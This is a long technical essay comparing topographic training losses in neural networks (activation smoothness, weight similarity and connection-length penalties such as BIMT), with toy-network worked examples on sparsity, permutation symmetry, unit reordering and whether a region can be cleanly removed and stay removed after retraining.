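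Suppose two units share a signal that takes the values 10, 20, 30 and 40 on four images. One unit adds 1, −1, −1 and 1 to it, and the other subtracts the same amounts, so their activations are 11, 19, 29, 41 and 9, 21, 31, 39. The units correlate at 0.98, which makes the activation-smoothness loss almost zero, even though their individual signals are exact opposites. A later layer can subtract one unit from the other to remove the shared signal and recover the difference. The loss is therefore low although the individual signals have not become more alike and needn't form a map.

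This shortcut does less to lower TDANN's relative loss, which falls only if near pairs correlate more than distant ones. A signal shared by the whole layer raises the correlations of near and distant pairs alike. The failure of localization is therefore evidence against rewarding only the correlation between neighbours, not against TDANN or TopoLM.

Weight similarity has no such shortcut, because it acts on the weights themselves. It reduced the effective dimensionality, and rescaling did not reverse this, so those networks probably lost some variety in their responses. Accuracy did not fall in the ResNet-34, but on the small colour photographs both losses reduced it by up to two percentage points at high strengths, and weight similarity reduced it more.

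Weight similarity also made the networks more robust to damage in the connections from the spatial layer to the outputs. When Truong and Hasson added random noise to those weights in the digit networks, accuracy fell by up to 5% with weight similarity and up to 20% with activation smoothness. Weight similarity had the same advantage in the ResNet-34. On noisy images, activation smoothness tended to do best in the small networks. In the ResNet-34, both losses helped against most kinds of noise but usually hurt when random pixels turned black or white.

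They also tried to fool the ResNet-34 by changing pixels slightly in the direction most likely to cause a mistake. The network with the stronger weight-similarity loss still classified half of the test images correctly under every change they tried, compared with 36% for the stronger activation-smoothness loss and 25% for the control. Successful attacks needed about the same amount of change in every network.

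Both losses made units active more often. In the ResNet-34, the average unit was silent for about 35% of images in the control and about 18% or fewer with either loss. This sparsity of activity is separate from the number of weights a network can do without. In the small networks, activation smoothness produced the largest share of units highly selective for one category but localized them poorly, so strong selectivity in individual units does not guarantee a map.

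Neither arm of this comparison penalizes connection length. The layer's inputs are averages over the whole image and have no positions, so the connections from them have no length to penalize.

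## How each loss interacts with weight sparsity

A length penalty increases with every nonzero weight on a connection that has a length, so it pushes a network toward having few such weights. An activation-smoothness loss has no term for the weights. It encourages units to repeat one another, and a redundant network can lose many of its weights without much harm, a tolerance that is easy to mistake for sparsity.

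### A separate price for each connection

The BIMT penalty, λ Σ d|w|, is L1 with its own strength, λd, for each weight. Suppose the task loss for one weight is ½h(w − w₀)², where w₀ is the positive value that minimizes it and h measures how steeply it rises on either side. Adding λd|w| moves the minimum to

w = w₀ − λd/h if w₀ > λd/h, and w = 0 otherwise.

In Liu and colleagues' formula tasks, connection lengths ranged from 0.1 to 2.1. With h = 1 and λ = 0.1, the penalty reduces the weight of the shortest connection by 0.01 and that of the longest by up to 0.21. A weight that would be 0.2 without the penalty becomes 0.19 on the shortest connection and exactly zero on the longest. A connection of length d and unpenalized weight w₀ disappears once λ reaches hw₀/d, so the connections that help least for their length disappear first. A long connection can still outlast a short one if the task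 needs it enough.

We can also write v = dw. The penalty then becomes λ Σ|v|, which is plain L1, and each connection multiplies its signal by v/d. A length penalty is therefore equivalent to plain L1 on a network that divides each signal by the length of its connection.

Two of Liu and colleagues' networks illustrate the rule. In the digit network, BIMT removed the connections from pixels at the edge of the image, which are always zero. Those weights don't affect the task loss, so any λ above zero eliminates them. In the network for the two crescents, training first kept connections to both outputs, then only those to one. One set was enough because only the difference between the two outputs affects the answer, and the difference in length probably broke the tie that plain L1 would have left.

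Setting A = 0 turns the penalty into plain L1 but also weakens it. Two positions chosen at random in a layer are on average a third of its width apart, so the average length is about 0.77 with A = 2 and y* = 0.1, but only 0.1 with A = 0. At the same λ, removing the distance term therefore cuts the average penalty on a weight nearly eightfold. In the pruning test, L1 with the distance term did better than L1 alone. If both networks had the same λ, some of that advantage may have come from the stronger penalty rather than from distance. Mészáros and colleagues avoided this problem in their comparison by rescaling distances.

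### Penalties that shrink weights without removing them

Jacobs and Jordan's penalty never brings a small weight to zero, because each step of gradient descent subtracts a fixed fraction of the weight, whereas L1 subtracts a fixed amount. If a weight halves every 100 steps, about a thousandth of it is left after 1,000 steps. When the task loss pulls the weight away from zero with a small slope g, the weight settles near g/(2λd), so doubling the length d halves the weight. In ITN, which squares the distance, a connection ten times as long has a hundredth of the weight.

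The penalty levels off for large weights, which changes how a network can carry a given total weight over a given distance with the smallest penalty. The table shows totals of 4 and 0.4 divided among connections of length 1.

| Penalty | One weight of 4 | Four weights of 1 | One weight of 0.4 | Four weights of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| \|w\| | 4 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| w² | 16 | 4 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
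| w²/(1 + w²) | 0.94 | 2 | 0.14 | 0.04 |

The L1 penalty is the same however a given total weight is divided among connections, while the squared penalty is always lower when the weight is spread out. The levelling penalty favours spreading the weight when individual weights are below 1/√3 (about 0.58) and concentrating it when they are above. Once a long connection passes this point, the pressure to shrink it weakens as it grows, so the network can keep a few strong long connections among many weak ones.

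Blauch and colleagues tested whether ITN needed its weaker connections. They set all but the largest 1% of weights, by absolute size, to zero in the spatial layers and in the connections from those layers to the outputs. This leaves each unit with an average of about ten of the 1,024 connections it can receive from the excitatory sheet below. They report minimal loss of performance in the main model. The length penalty was the only penalty on the size of these weights, but it may not be the only reason the loss was so small. Blauch and colleagues also added random noise to every connection during training, and a network trained with unreliable connections may tolerate losing some.

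Blauch and colleagues then measured the average squared length of the surviving connections, ignoring their strength. This average fell steadily as λ rose to 0.1, then levelled off and rose as λ increased further, even though the penalty itself kept falling. They suggest that higher values of λ lowered the penalty in other ways, such as shrinking small long-range weights further and making less use of units near the edges of the grid. Layer normalization may also have helped, because it lets the network shrink many weights together with little effect on its outputs, which lowers the penalty without shortening the connections.

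So a falling length penalty does not guarantee that the important connections are getting shorter. The methods section gives the main model's λ as 0.05 and the results section gives 0.5, so it is hard to say which side of the turning point the model is on. If 0.5 is right, the λ that produced the best maps was already past the point where the strong connections stopped getting shorter.

### Rescaling a unit

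Rescaling a rectified linear unit's weights affects the two families of loss differently. Multiplying the unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number c multiplies its activation by c. Dividing its outgoing weights by c then cancels the change, so the network computes the same function. The unit's correlations with other units also stay the same, because Pearson correlation doesn't depend on scale. An activation-smoothness loss is therefore the same for every c, however large or small the weights become.

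The length penalty does change. Let a be the unit's total charge for incoming weights and bias, Σ d|w|, and b its total charge for outgoing weights. After rescaling, the charge is

ca + b/c

This is lowest when c = √(b/a), where both parts equal √(ab) and the total is 2√(ab). For example, an A unit in the four-unit network is half a step from its input and half a step from its output. If its incoming weight is 4 and its outgoing weight is 1/4, then a = 2 and b = 1/8, for a total of 2.125. With c = 1/4, both weights become 1 and the total falls to 1.

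A length penalty also removes duplicate units, because the penalty on a path grows with the square root of the path's strength. Suppose a unit has one incoming weight w over distance d₁ and one outgoing weight v over distance d₂. The strength of the path through it is wv, and once the weights are balanced, the penalty on the path is 2√(d₁d₂|wv|). If n identical units split that strength equally, their total penalty is √n times that of a single unit. For two units the ratio is √2, which matches the wire lengths of 2 for the pair of A units and 1.41 for a single one. The same holds for plain L1, with both distances set to 1.

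Under L2 regularization, the squared penalty for the same path after balancing is 2√(d₁d₂)|wv|. This is proportional to the path's strength, so splitting one unit into n identical units leaves the total penalty unchanged, whereas under L1 merging identical units lowers it.

### What a smoothness loss does instead

To lower a smoothness loss, training has to change what units respond to, and the simplest way to make two units correlate is to make them nearly identical. In the 2025 preprint of their study, Truong and Hasson found that activation smoothness did this to some pairs of units and left others almost uncorrelated. At the highest strength, about 21% of all pairs in the digit networks had correlations near 1. Truong and Hasson describe the loss as creating pairs of highly correlated units, but these units must have formed large groups. Splitting 121 units into separate pairs would account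 for only 60 of the 7,260 possible pairs, or less than 1%, while a single group of 56 nearly identical units would account for about 21%.

Effective dimensionality measures this kind of repetition. It comes from the eigenvalues eᵢ of the covariance matrix of the activations, which describe how much the layer varies along each of its independent directions:

effective dimensionality = (Σ eᵢ)² / Σ eᵢ²

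The effective dimensionality of a hundred units is 100 if they vary independently and by the same amount, and 1 if they all carry the same signal. The hidden layer of the four-unit network has eigenvalues 2, 2, 0 and 0, so its effective dimensionality is 2, whether the order is AABB or ABAB.

Margalit and colleagues measured it in the later TDANN layer that they compared with the human ventral temporal cortex.

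| | No spatial loss | Relative loss, α = 0.25 | Absolute loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on unlabelled images | 27.8 | 13.2 | 6.5 |
| Trained to name objects | 76.8 | 42.7 | |

The effective dimensionality of the human data was 16.7. TDANN comes closer to this than the network without a spatial loss, but the match is only rough because a brain scan averages over many neurons, while the model's values come from individual units. The effective dimensionality of TDANN's other layers also approached about 15 at this strength.

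The table shows that repetition and orderly maps do not always go together. The network trained to name objects lost 44% of its effective dimensionality under the relative loss, yet its face map had almost no order. The network with the absolute loss had the most repetition but a less orderly face map than TDANN.

Truong and Hasson's results are less clear. In the preprint, strengthening either the activation smoothness loss or the weight similarity loss lowered effective dimensionality, although at the weakest setting it was higher than in the control. In the final version, they conclude that only weight similarity compressed the layer. The result may depend on whether the dimensionality measure includes a signal shared by the whole layer, like the one in their larger network.

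Low dimensionality and weight sparsity are different properties. Suppose each of 100 units receives a different one of 100 independent inputs through a single weight. Only 100 of the 10,000 possible weights are nonzero, but the effective dimensionality is 100. If every unit instead sums all the inputs with equal weights, the effective dimensionality is 1 and all 10,000 weights are nonzero.

### Why smooth networks tolerate pruning

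Pruning experiments do not always separate the two. In *Introducing topography in convolutional neural networks* (2022), Poli and colleagues trained convolutional networks with a loss that makes the similarity between two filters' responses fall with the distance between the filters. They then removed whole channels, each containing all the units that apply one filter, and did not retrain the networks.

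| | With the smoothness loss | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before pruning | 91.9% | 92.45% |
| Accuracy after removing 62% of channels | 62.0% | 40.6% |

The smooth network lost about 30 percentage points and the ordinary one about 52. Neither would be much use without further training, but redundancy explains the large difference between them well. If several channels carry nearly the same signal, the network can lose some of them and keep the information, even when none of their weights is close to zero.

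Deb and colleagues instead removed individual weights, starting with the smallest, up to 80% of them. They call this L1 pruning because it ranks weights by absolute value, but the networks had not been trained with an L1 penalty. When pruned, networks trained with TopoLoss, their weight-similarity loss, lost less performance than ordinary ones in two sizes of image network and in a language model. Deb and colleagues conclude that TopoLoss produces sparser weights.

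Robustness to weight pruning is better evidence of sparsity than robustness to channel removal, but it is still indirect. Redundancy protects a network less against weight pruning than against the loss of whole units. If two neighbours have identical incoming weights, pruning removes the same small weights from both, and the errors add up instead of averaging out. But the network may still tolerate errors in its weights for reasons other than sparsity. Truong and Hasson's weight-similarity networks were more robust to random noise in their outgoing weights, which doesn't require any weight to be near zero. TopoLoss uses cosine similarity, which doesn't itself favour small weights.

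A histogram of the weights or the shape of the pruning curve would show more directly whether a network is sparse or only tolerates pruning. A network in which 80% of the weights are zero loses nothing until pruning passes 80%, and then deteriorates quickly, as BIMT's crescent network did when Liu and colleagues deleted any of its few remaining weights. A network that only tolerates pruning should start to get worse earlier and decline more gradually.

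Deb and colleagues' other test measures redundancy. In the language model, they replaced each sheet of weights with a coarser one, removing 80% of the weights in the layers trained with TopoLoss. This shrank the whole model by 19%, from 125.6 million parameters to 102.3 million. The model largely kept its performance, especially when the spatial loss had been strong. A coarser sheet works well when neighbouring weights are alike, whatever their size. The same operation reduced the performance of convolutional networks to zero, so smooth weights do not make every architecture compressible in this way.

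In the preprint, Truong and Hasson attribute the pruning results to redundancy, but in the final version they say the results suggest "a sparser distribution of weight values". Redundancy is the safer explanation, at least for the removal of channels. The method of pruning also matters for their networks. One common rule removes units that are inactive for most inputs, and it would remove fewer units here because both spatial losses made units active more often.

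### Adding L1 to a smoothness loss

A smoothness loss and an L1 penalty conflict when combined to get a functional map with few weights. Duplicate units lower the smoothness loss, but the L1 penalty is √n times as large for n duplicates as for one unit. A strong L1 penalty can also make a unit completely inactive. An inactive unit's correlation with its neighbours is zero divided by zero, so the smoothness loss needs an extra rule for such units.

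The network can avoid this conflict in an unhelpful way, because a unit can correlate with its neighbour without contributing to the output. In the four-unit network, one A unit can have incoming and outgoing weights of √2 and carry the whole signal to p, while the other has an incoming weight of 0.01 and no outgoing connection. If the B units are weighted the same way, the outputs are still p = 2u and q = 2v, and the mean correlation between neighbours is still 2/3. The sum of absolute weights falls from 8 to about 5.68, almost as low as it would be without the extra units.

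Both terms would then be low, but half the map would consist of faint copies with no influence on the outputs. Training might not find this solution. Many implementations add a small constant to the denominator of the correlation, which would at least stop the copies from becoming arbitrarily faint. A researcher could check for the copies by scoring the map using only units that affect the outputs.

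Poli and colleagues came close to testing whether a smooth map survives weight sparsity when they used weight decay, a form of L2 regularization, both with and without the smoothness loss. Combining the two lowered accuracy by about half a percentage point and made the network easier to prune. But L2 neither sets weights to zero nor favours merging exact duplicates, so it leaves the redundancy between neighbouring units in place. An L1 penalty would act against that redundancy, so the L2 result is only weak evidence about whether the map would survive one.

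## How each loss breaks permutation symmetry

A loss term breaks permutation symmetry if its value depends on the order of the units, and this is true of both spatial losses. The four-unit network is small enough that we can list every order and see which ones give the lowest value of each loss.

### Twenty-four orders of one network

Four hidden units can be arranged in 4! = 24 orders. Two of the units are identical copies of type A and the other two of type B, so the 24 orders form six patterns of four orders each. As before, u and p are fixed on the left at position 1.5, and v and q on the right at 3.5.

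| Pattern | Number of orders | Total wire | Mean correlation of adjacent hidden units |
|---|---|---|---|
| AABB | 4 | 4 | 2/3 |
| ABAB | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| ABBA | 4 | 10 | 1/3 |
| BAAB | 4 | 10 | 1/3 |
| BABA | 4 | 12 | 0 |
| BBAA | 4 | 16 | 2/3 |

Only 4 orders reach the minimum wire length of 4, but 8 reach the best mean correlation. The additional four have the pattern BBAA, which keeps units of the same type together but puts both types on the wrong side, giving the longest wire of all. The relative loss, which compares all six pairs of units instead of only adjacent ones, also ties AABB with BBAA. At spacing 1 it is 0.32 for both, 1.19 for ABBA and BAAB, and 1.49 for ABAB and BABA.

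BBAA is the mirror image of AABB, and a mirror image preserves every distance between hidden units. A loss that depends only on those distances and on the units' responses therefore has the same value for both. The connection-length penalty can differ between them because the inputs and outputs stay where they are. The four orders within a pattern differ only in which identical copy comes first, so each loss is the same for all four.

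If the two inputs can also swap places, as can the two outputs, there are 96 arrangements. Eight have the minimum wire, namely the original four and their mirror images with every layer reversed. Thirty-two have the best correlation, because the hidden layer can be reversed regardless of the order of the inputs and outputs.

### The symmetries that remain

A square sheet looks the same after any of eight moves: four rotations, each with or without a reflection. In a fully connected network with L such sheets, a within-layer smoothness loss stays the same when any sheet is rotated or reflected on its own, so every layout has 8ᴸ equivalents, or 512 for three sheets. With a length penalty on the connections between layers, rotating one sheet by itself lengthens its connections to the next. The sheets must therefore all move together, which leaves only eight equivalent layouts, and fixing the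 positions of the inputs normally reduces these to one.

The difference depends on which connections have a length as well as on the type of loss. In *Growing Brains*, Liu and colleagues applied the distance term only to connections between hidden units, so their single sheet could also rotate freely. The patches of the Interactive Topographic Network kept consistent positions only after a second length penalty anchored its sheet to the visual input.

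A 20 × 20 sheet has 400! orders, more than 10⁸⁶⁸, and either kind of loss leaves only a handful of exact ties unless some units are duplicates. But if wire length matters, even these few ties can be harmful, as BBAA shows. A loss that ranks nearly all orders is also useful only if training can find a good order.

### Why units get stuck

Suppose training has produced ABAB and the two middle units need to trade places. Gradient descent changes weights in small steps, so it would have to turn the B unit at position 2 into an A unit while turning the A unit at position 3 into a B. The networks before and after the swap both compute the right outputs. Halfway along the straight path between them, every input and output weight of the two middle units is 1/2, so the first output is p = 1.5u + 0.5v instead of 2u, and q is wrong in the same way.

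Training need not follow a straight path, but any path is hard to start. A unit at a new position needs both an incoming and an outgoing weight to carry u to p. While one weight is zero, the other does nothing useful, so the task loss doesn't make it grow and a length penalty shrinks it. The toy network can avoid this problem because its misplaced copies can shrink while the well-placed ones compensate, but this isn't possible for a unit with no duplicate.

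Real networks have similar barriers, and much of the barrier can come from the order of their units. In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) trained pairs of networks from different random starts and averaged their weights in varying proportions. The mixtures usually performed much worse than either original. Reordering one network's units to match the other's reduced the mixtures' loss, and it removed the barrier entirely for two residual networks trained on small photographs.

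BIMT gets past these barriers by swapping units. A swap moves a unit's incoming and outgoing weights with it, so the function stays the same while the wire may become shorter. Testing every order is impossible, so Liu and colleagues give each unit an importance score, the sum of the absolute values of all its incoming and outgoing weights. For each of the k highest-scoring units in a layer, they find the best swap and make it if it shortens the wire. The computation grows as nkL for L layers of n units. They used k = 6 for the formula tasks and k = 30 for several others. In the toy network, two swaps turn BBAA into ABAB and then AABB, cutting the wire length from 16 to 8 to 4.

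Swaps can also get stuck, because they change one layer at a time. Suppose the toy network has a second hidden layer, in which each unit receives a weight of 1 from one unit of the same type in the first. If both layers have the order BBAA, with connected units directly above one another, the total wire is 16. Reordering only one layer can't shorten it, because moving units closer to their input or output moves them at least as far, overall, from the units they connect to in the other hidden layer. Reversing both layers reduces the total to 4.

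Ainsworth and colleagues encountered the same contrast when matching two networks. Finding the best order for one layer's units, with the other layers fixed, is a linear assignment problem, which standard algorithms solve quickly. They proved that finding the best orders for all layers together is NP-hard once there are more than two weight matrices, so no efficient exact method is likely to exist. Their proof doesn't cover shortening wire, but the one-layer approach also applies to wire length in a feedforward network. With the adjacent layers fixed, the length of each hidden unit's wire depends only on that unit's position, so an exact solver could replace BIMT's trial swaps within a layer.

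A smoothness loss is harder to minimize by reordering units, even within one layer, because each unit's position can't be scored separately. The best position for a unit depends on which units occupy the neighbouring positions.

### Positions set before training, at random or by gradient descent

Margalit and colleagues searched for an arrangement of units before the main training of TDANN. They rearranged the units of a trained network, trying 500 swaps of random pairs in each of 10,000 randomly chosen neighbourhoods, and then reset the network's weights.

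Resetting the weights erases what each unit responded to, but units that shared a filter still share one afterwards. The layout from the search probably preserves a consistent pattern of which filters sit side by side across the sheet, so a change that smooths one part of the map also smooths the others. The shared filters also restrict relabelling, because only whole filters, not individual units, can trade places without changing the network's function.

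TopoLM has no such search. Rathi and colleagues gave the units of each layer random positions, arranged differently in every layer, and let training fit the weights to them. The different arrangements prevent the network from lowering the spatial loss by copying one map through every layer instead of learning a new one for each. Copying would otherwise be easy because a transformer layer adds its output to the output of the layers before it, so a smooth pattern can pass upward almost unchanged. When the researchers trained a version with the same arrangement in every layer, the network did copy one map, and the same pattern of nouns and verbs appeared throughout.

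With random arrangements, two units that touch on one 28 × 28 sheet have only about a 1% chance of touching on the next, so a map copied between layers would look scrambled. Copying is a shortcut for a smoothness loss, but it is close to the ideal solution for a length penalty, because connections between two sheets are shortest when related units sit directly above each other. TopoLM's random arrangements remove that alignment by design, so its smooth maps are weak evidence about the wiring between layers.

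Other methods make positions trainable. In the network of Erb and colleagues, each weight is the inverse of the distance between the units it connects, so a unit's position affects the task loss and gradient descent can move it. They first kept each layer in its own plane. When they let units leave their planes, accuracy on handwritten digits rose from 92.2% to 93.4% and the layers spread into one another. Because the function depends on distances, shifting or rotating the whole network would not change it, but rearranging the units to look neater would.

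### Transformers restrict some orders and allow rotations

Transformer layers add their outputs to a running total called the residual stream. Every layer also reads from it, so all layers must use the same order for its coordinates. When Liu and colleagues applied BIMT to a transformer, they therefore had to apply the same swaps to every layer on the residual stream.

This changes the count of leftover symmetries for TopoLM, whose spatial units are the outputs that each layer adds to the residual stream. Relabelling one layer's units to rotate its sheet would relabel the same coordinates in every other layer. Those layers have their own random arrangements, so the relabelling would scramble their sheets instead of rotating them. The 8ᴸ equivalent orderings therefore disappear, and almost certainly only the original remains.

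Attention layers divide their units into heads, which operate independently. Units can swap places within a head, and so can whole heads, but a unit can't move to another head by itself. With two heads of two units each, only 2! × 2! × 2! = 8 of the 24 orders are available. The hidden units of a feed-forward layer can go in any order. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, therefore use a separate permutation for each feed-forward layer when they align two transformers, and a single transformation for the entire residual stream.

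That single transformation doesn't have to be a permutation. Many transformers use RMSNorm, which divides a list of activations by its overall size. Rotating the list doesn't change its size, so Li and Shen (2026) can rotate all the coordinates together and adjust the weights to keep the function the same in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*. The embeddings, every layer and the output head must share the rotation, as *ARO* (2026) points out. Theus and colleagues show how to rewrite LayerNorm, the normalization used in GPT-2, as RMSNorm with adjusted weights.

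Attention heads have even more internal freedom. A head compares two sets of signals, called queries and keys, and Li and Shen note that any invertible mixing of the queries can be undone in the keys. Similarly, any invertible mixing of the values a head reads can be undone in its output weights. Some ways of encoding word order limit this freedom.

Rotations matter because they change correlations. If two coordinates carry independent signals with variances of 4 and 1, their correlation is 0. Rotating the axes by 45° makes the coordinates carry the sum and the difference of the signals, and their correlation becomes (4 − 1)/(4 + 1) = 0.6. A smoothness loss on the residual stream could therefore fall without changing what the network computes. In TopoLM, one rotation would have to suit 24 differently arranged sheets, which should limit the gain. L1 and length penalties also change under rotation,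 so even plain L1 favours some axes over others, though reordering the axes doesn't change it.

### What reordering cannot do

Reordering a trained network changes where its units are but not what they do. In the toy network, the two A units are the only pair you can silence to eliminate just p, in any order. A better layout puts that pair in one region, but it can't create such a pair in a network that doesn't have one.

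A network can have an excellent map without any such pair. Suppose the A and B units are replaced with two units that compute u + v, called S, and two that compute u − v, called D. With outgoing weights of 1/2 or −1/2, the outputs are still p = 2u and q = 2v. S and D are uncorrelated, so the order SSDD has two patches and the same smoothness loss as AABB.

| | AABB | SSDD |
|---|---|---|
| Mean correlation of adjacent hidden units | 2/3 | 2/3 |
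| Sum of absolute weights (L1) | 8 | 12 |
| Total wire | 4 | 15 |
| Outputs after silencing the first two units | p = 0, q = 2v | p = u − v, q = v − u |

Silencing any S or D unit damages both outputs, and p disappears only when all four are silent. Reordering the units changes neither this nor the wire length, which is 15 in all 24 orders because S and D units have weights of the same size. To separate the outputs, training has to change the weights. A length penalty encourages this because AABB has less wire, and plain L1 encourages it because AABB has smaller weights. The smoothness loss on the hidden layer neither encourages nor discourages it.

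A suitable control is a network trained without the spatial loss and then reordered to minimize that loss. If silencing regions works equally well in both networks, the spatial loss contributed only a layout that a researcher could have added later. If it works better in the spatially trained network, and the search for an order was thorough, that network's weights must differ in a way that reordering can't reproduce. The two networks should also have similar accuracy and weight sparsity. Random shuffles, the baseline in *Growing Brains*, can't replace this control, because a well-reordered L1 network could beat them too.

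The closest existing comparison is Nainani's *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). He trained digit classifiers with L1 alone, with swaps, with the distance term, and with both. He then searched each network for units that detect closed loops by copying activations from an image of an 8 into the network's processing of a 3 and checking which ones moved the output toward the output for the 8. He also searched for units that detect straight lines. The error in the table is the difference between the selected circuit's output and the full network's.

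| | Loops: error | Loops: circuit sparsity | Lines: error | Lines: circuit sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 2.34 | 95.5% | 1.38 | 95.6% |
| L1 with swaps | 1.95 | 96.3% | 1.69 | 95.8% |
| L1 with distance | 1.80 | 98.2% | 1.47 | 98.1% |
| BIMT (both) | 1.27 | 98.6% | 1.33 | 98.4% |

Swaps without the distance term should in theory produce the same network as L1 up to reordering, since L1 treats all positions alike. The small differences between the first two rows are probably due to chance or to the optimizer, which may not move its record of past steps along with the weights. Other differences of that size may have the same causes. The gain in sparsity from the distance term is much larger and appears in both searches, so the term probably did change the weights, though part of the gain may come from a stronger overall penalty. The errors are weaker evidence of an effect, because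 for lines the four networks are within each other's margins.

Swaps also raised memory use during training by about half and made training much slower. Without a distance term, a single reordering at the end of training would give the same layout for less work. Swapping during training can matter when the loss includes a distance term, because a swap changes the lengths of a unit's connections and therefore which weights the penalty shrinks next.

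*Growing Brains* also measures how many active units a network needs to reach a given accuracy, which doesn't depend on the order of the units. BIMT needed fewer active units than L1 on the two-dimensional sheet. When Liu and colleagues put the units on a line, or used the harder set of 84 tasks, the two methods needed about the same number, even though BIMT's functional groups were still far more compact. Reordering the units in the L1 networks would show how much of that compactness came from layout alone.

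## Whether a region can be cut out cleanly

Units can form patches, or separate in a drawing, and still depend on one another so much that a researcher can't safely remove any of them. The direct test is to remove some and measure what the network loses.

An excision is clean if the network loses the target ability, keeps its other abilities, and doesn't regain the target ability after brief retraining. Its score on the target should be compared with that of a network that never learned it, not with zero. A language model that has never read about virology can still predict many of the words in a virology paper, because most of them are ordinary English.

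Removing a region can spare other abilities only if they don't rely on the same units. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) describes an extreme case in a network that represents many features in a smaller hidden layer. Two features can lie in opposite directions along one axis, so that positive activity signals one and negative activity the other. Removing the axis then removes both. If that axis is a single unit, no choice of region can separate the two features.

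The third test is necessary because a network can stop giving an answer while keeping nearly everything needed to produce it. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) describes edits that stopped a test model from outputting a secret. The edited model needed only one to three steps of retraining on the secret to output it with more than 90% probability, depending on which weights the edit had changed. The unedited model needed two. Any network can learn an ability with enough training, so here too the fair comparison is with a network that never had the ability.

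### What a limit on wire protects

Let M be the set of units to silence, and let aⱼ be the activity of unit j in M. A unit i outside M receives that activity through the weight wᵢⱼ. Silencing M changes the input to unit i by

Δzᵢ = −Σ wᵢⱼaⱼ

where the sum runs over the units in M. If no activity in M is larger than a, the inputs to any group of remaining units change by at most a times the sum of the absolute weights from M to that group.

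A length penalty limits this sum for distant units. Suppose training has brought the total length cost, Σ d|w|, down to C. Every connection of length g or more contributes at least g|w| to the total, so

Σ|w| over connections of length g or more ≤ C/g

The inputs to all units at least g away from M therefore change by at most aC/g in total, and doubling g halves this limit. Plain L1 also limits the total weight, but its limit is the same for near and distant units.

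The limit gives almost no protection to units at the border of M. In BIMT's formula tasks, where connection lengths ranged from 0.1 to 2.1, the total weight of the longest connections can be at most about 0.48C, but that of the shortest can reach 10C. A cut is therefore safest where a gap separates the region from its neighbours, or where the units along the border matter little.

A border unit whose input has changed also passes the change on, and after several layers the damage may reach units far from M. A route that covers a sideways distance D in L steps must include at least one connection of length D/L or more, so the damage still has to cross a scarce long connection. But strong short connections before or after that point can amplify it. Damage can also spread through layer normalization, because a large change in a few units rescales all the others, even those with no connection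 to them.

Jacobs and Jordan's penalty levels off for large weights, so it limits the number of strong long connections but not their total weight. A connection of length g with a weight of at least 1 adds at least g/2 to the penalty. A network whose total penalty is C can therefore have at most 2C/g connections at least that long and that strong, but each could have a weight of 3 or 300.

An activation-smoothness loss sets no such limit, because it contains no weights. It gathers units that respond alike, so one compact cut can reach most of them. This helps with the first test, and a length penalty helps with the second.

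### Three cuts in the four-unit network

The toy network shows both effects. In its cross-connected version, each hidden unit also connects to the other output, with weights that cancel.

| Silenced positions | AABB | AABB with cross-connections |
|---|---|---|
| none | p = 2u, q = 2v | p = 2u, q = 2v |
| 1 | p = u, q = 2v | p = u, q = 2v − u |
| 1 and 2 | p = 0, q = 2v | p = 0, q = 2v |
| 1, 2 and 3 | p = 0, q = v | p = −v, q = v |

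The cut at positions 1 and 2 is equally clean in both networks because it removes both signals that cancel at q. The networks differ when the cut is one unit too small or too large. If it misses the second A unit, q stays intact in the plain network but has an error of −u in the cross-connected one. If it also removes a B unit, p becomes zero in the plain network but −v in the cross-connected one.

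The C/g limit is correct here but loose. Both A units are at least 1.5 steps from q, so g = 1.5. The plain network has C = 4, which limits the total weight of its connections of that length or more to about 2.7, and the actual total is 0. The cross-connected network has C = 12, so its limit is 8, and the actual total is 4. Someone who has the weights can calculate the exact change instead. The limit is mainly useful for showing what a length penalty encourages during training.

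Retraining affects the two networks differently even when the cut is exact. After the A units are removed, the cross-connected B units still have connections to p, with weights of 1 and −1. Suppose retraining changes only the weights from u to the B units, which start at zero, raising one to s and lowering the other to −s. The B units then respond with v + su and v − su. Their difference gives p = 2su, and their sum still gives q = 2v. At s = 1, the network has recovered p completely without harming q. With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent on the squared error averaged over the four input combinations restores 92% of p in five steps.

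In the plain network, the B units have no connection from u and none to p. Each of these weights has no effect while the other is zero, so gradient descent cannot begin to restore the ability. In practice, training usually leaves small weights instead of exact zeros, so the network would have to rebuild the ability, which would return slowly. The exact cut was equally good in both networks by the first two tests.

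A cut can also fail in a simpler way, by missing copies that lie outside it. Suppose a third A unit sits at position 5, beyond the B units. If the three A units contribute equally to p, silencing positions 1 and 2 leaves a third of it. If the third unit instead has no outgoing connection, p disappears, but the unit still carries u. Retraining then needs to adjust only one weight, and at the same step size, each step reduces the shortfall in p by a fifth.

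A smoothness loss encourages redundant copies. In a model like TopoLM, which can have several patches with the same preference, some of these copies may lie outside the region being removed. A length penalty or plain L1 penalty would tend to eliminate them.

### Visible modules that share one job

BIMT's modular-addition network has the most clearly visible modules in this comparison, and Liu and colleagues tested what happens without them. The network learns to add two whole numbers and give the remainder after division by 59. It represents each number as a list of 32 trainable values and passes the two lists through two hidden layers. After 20,000 training steps, a drawing of the network looks like a tree with three roots, each a separate module. In two of the modules, the representations of the 59 numbers form a circle, and in the third they form a three-dimensional bow tie.

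The intact network got every answer right. Removing one module cut accuracy to 15.25%, 29.33% or 33.67%, depending on the module. Liu and colleagues compare the way the modules work together on each answer to majority voting for error correction.

The results fit better with modules that each give every possible answer a weak score, which the network adds up, than with three reliable voters. If the voters were reliable, the other two would still agree after one was removed, and accuracy would barely fall. A module that scores answers by their positions on a circle gives the right answer only a slightly higher score than the ones beside it. With 59 points on the circle and a cosine as the score, the right answer gets 1 and its neighbours get 0.994. A second and third module that arrange the numbers differently can break these near-ties, and losing any one of them brings many errors back.

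Guessing would give an accuracy of 1.7%, so the two remaining modules still did 9 to 20 times better than chance. This means no single module holds the ability. The network also has only one task, so there is no other ability to check for damage. The experiment is therefore not a fair test of excision, but it does show that modules can be clearly visible without corresponding to anything a person would want to remove separately. The modules are separate in their wiring but share the work, much as Béna and Goodman found for two modules with too many connections between them.

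Nainani came closer to studying separate abilities by testing BIMT in automated circuit discovery, looking for the units that detect closed loops in handwritten digits and for those that detect straight lines. BIMT's circuits were sparser than L1's, and for loops they also matched the full network better.

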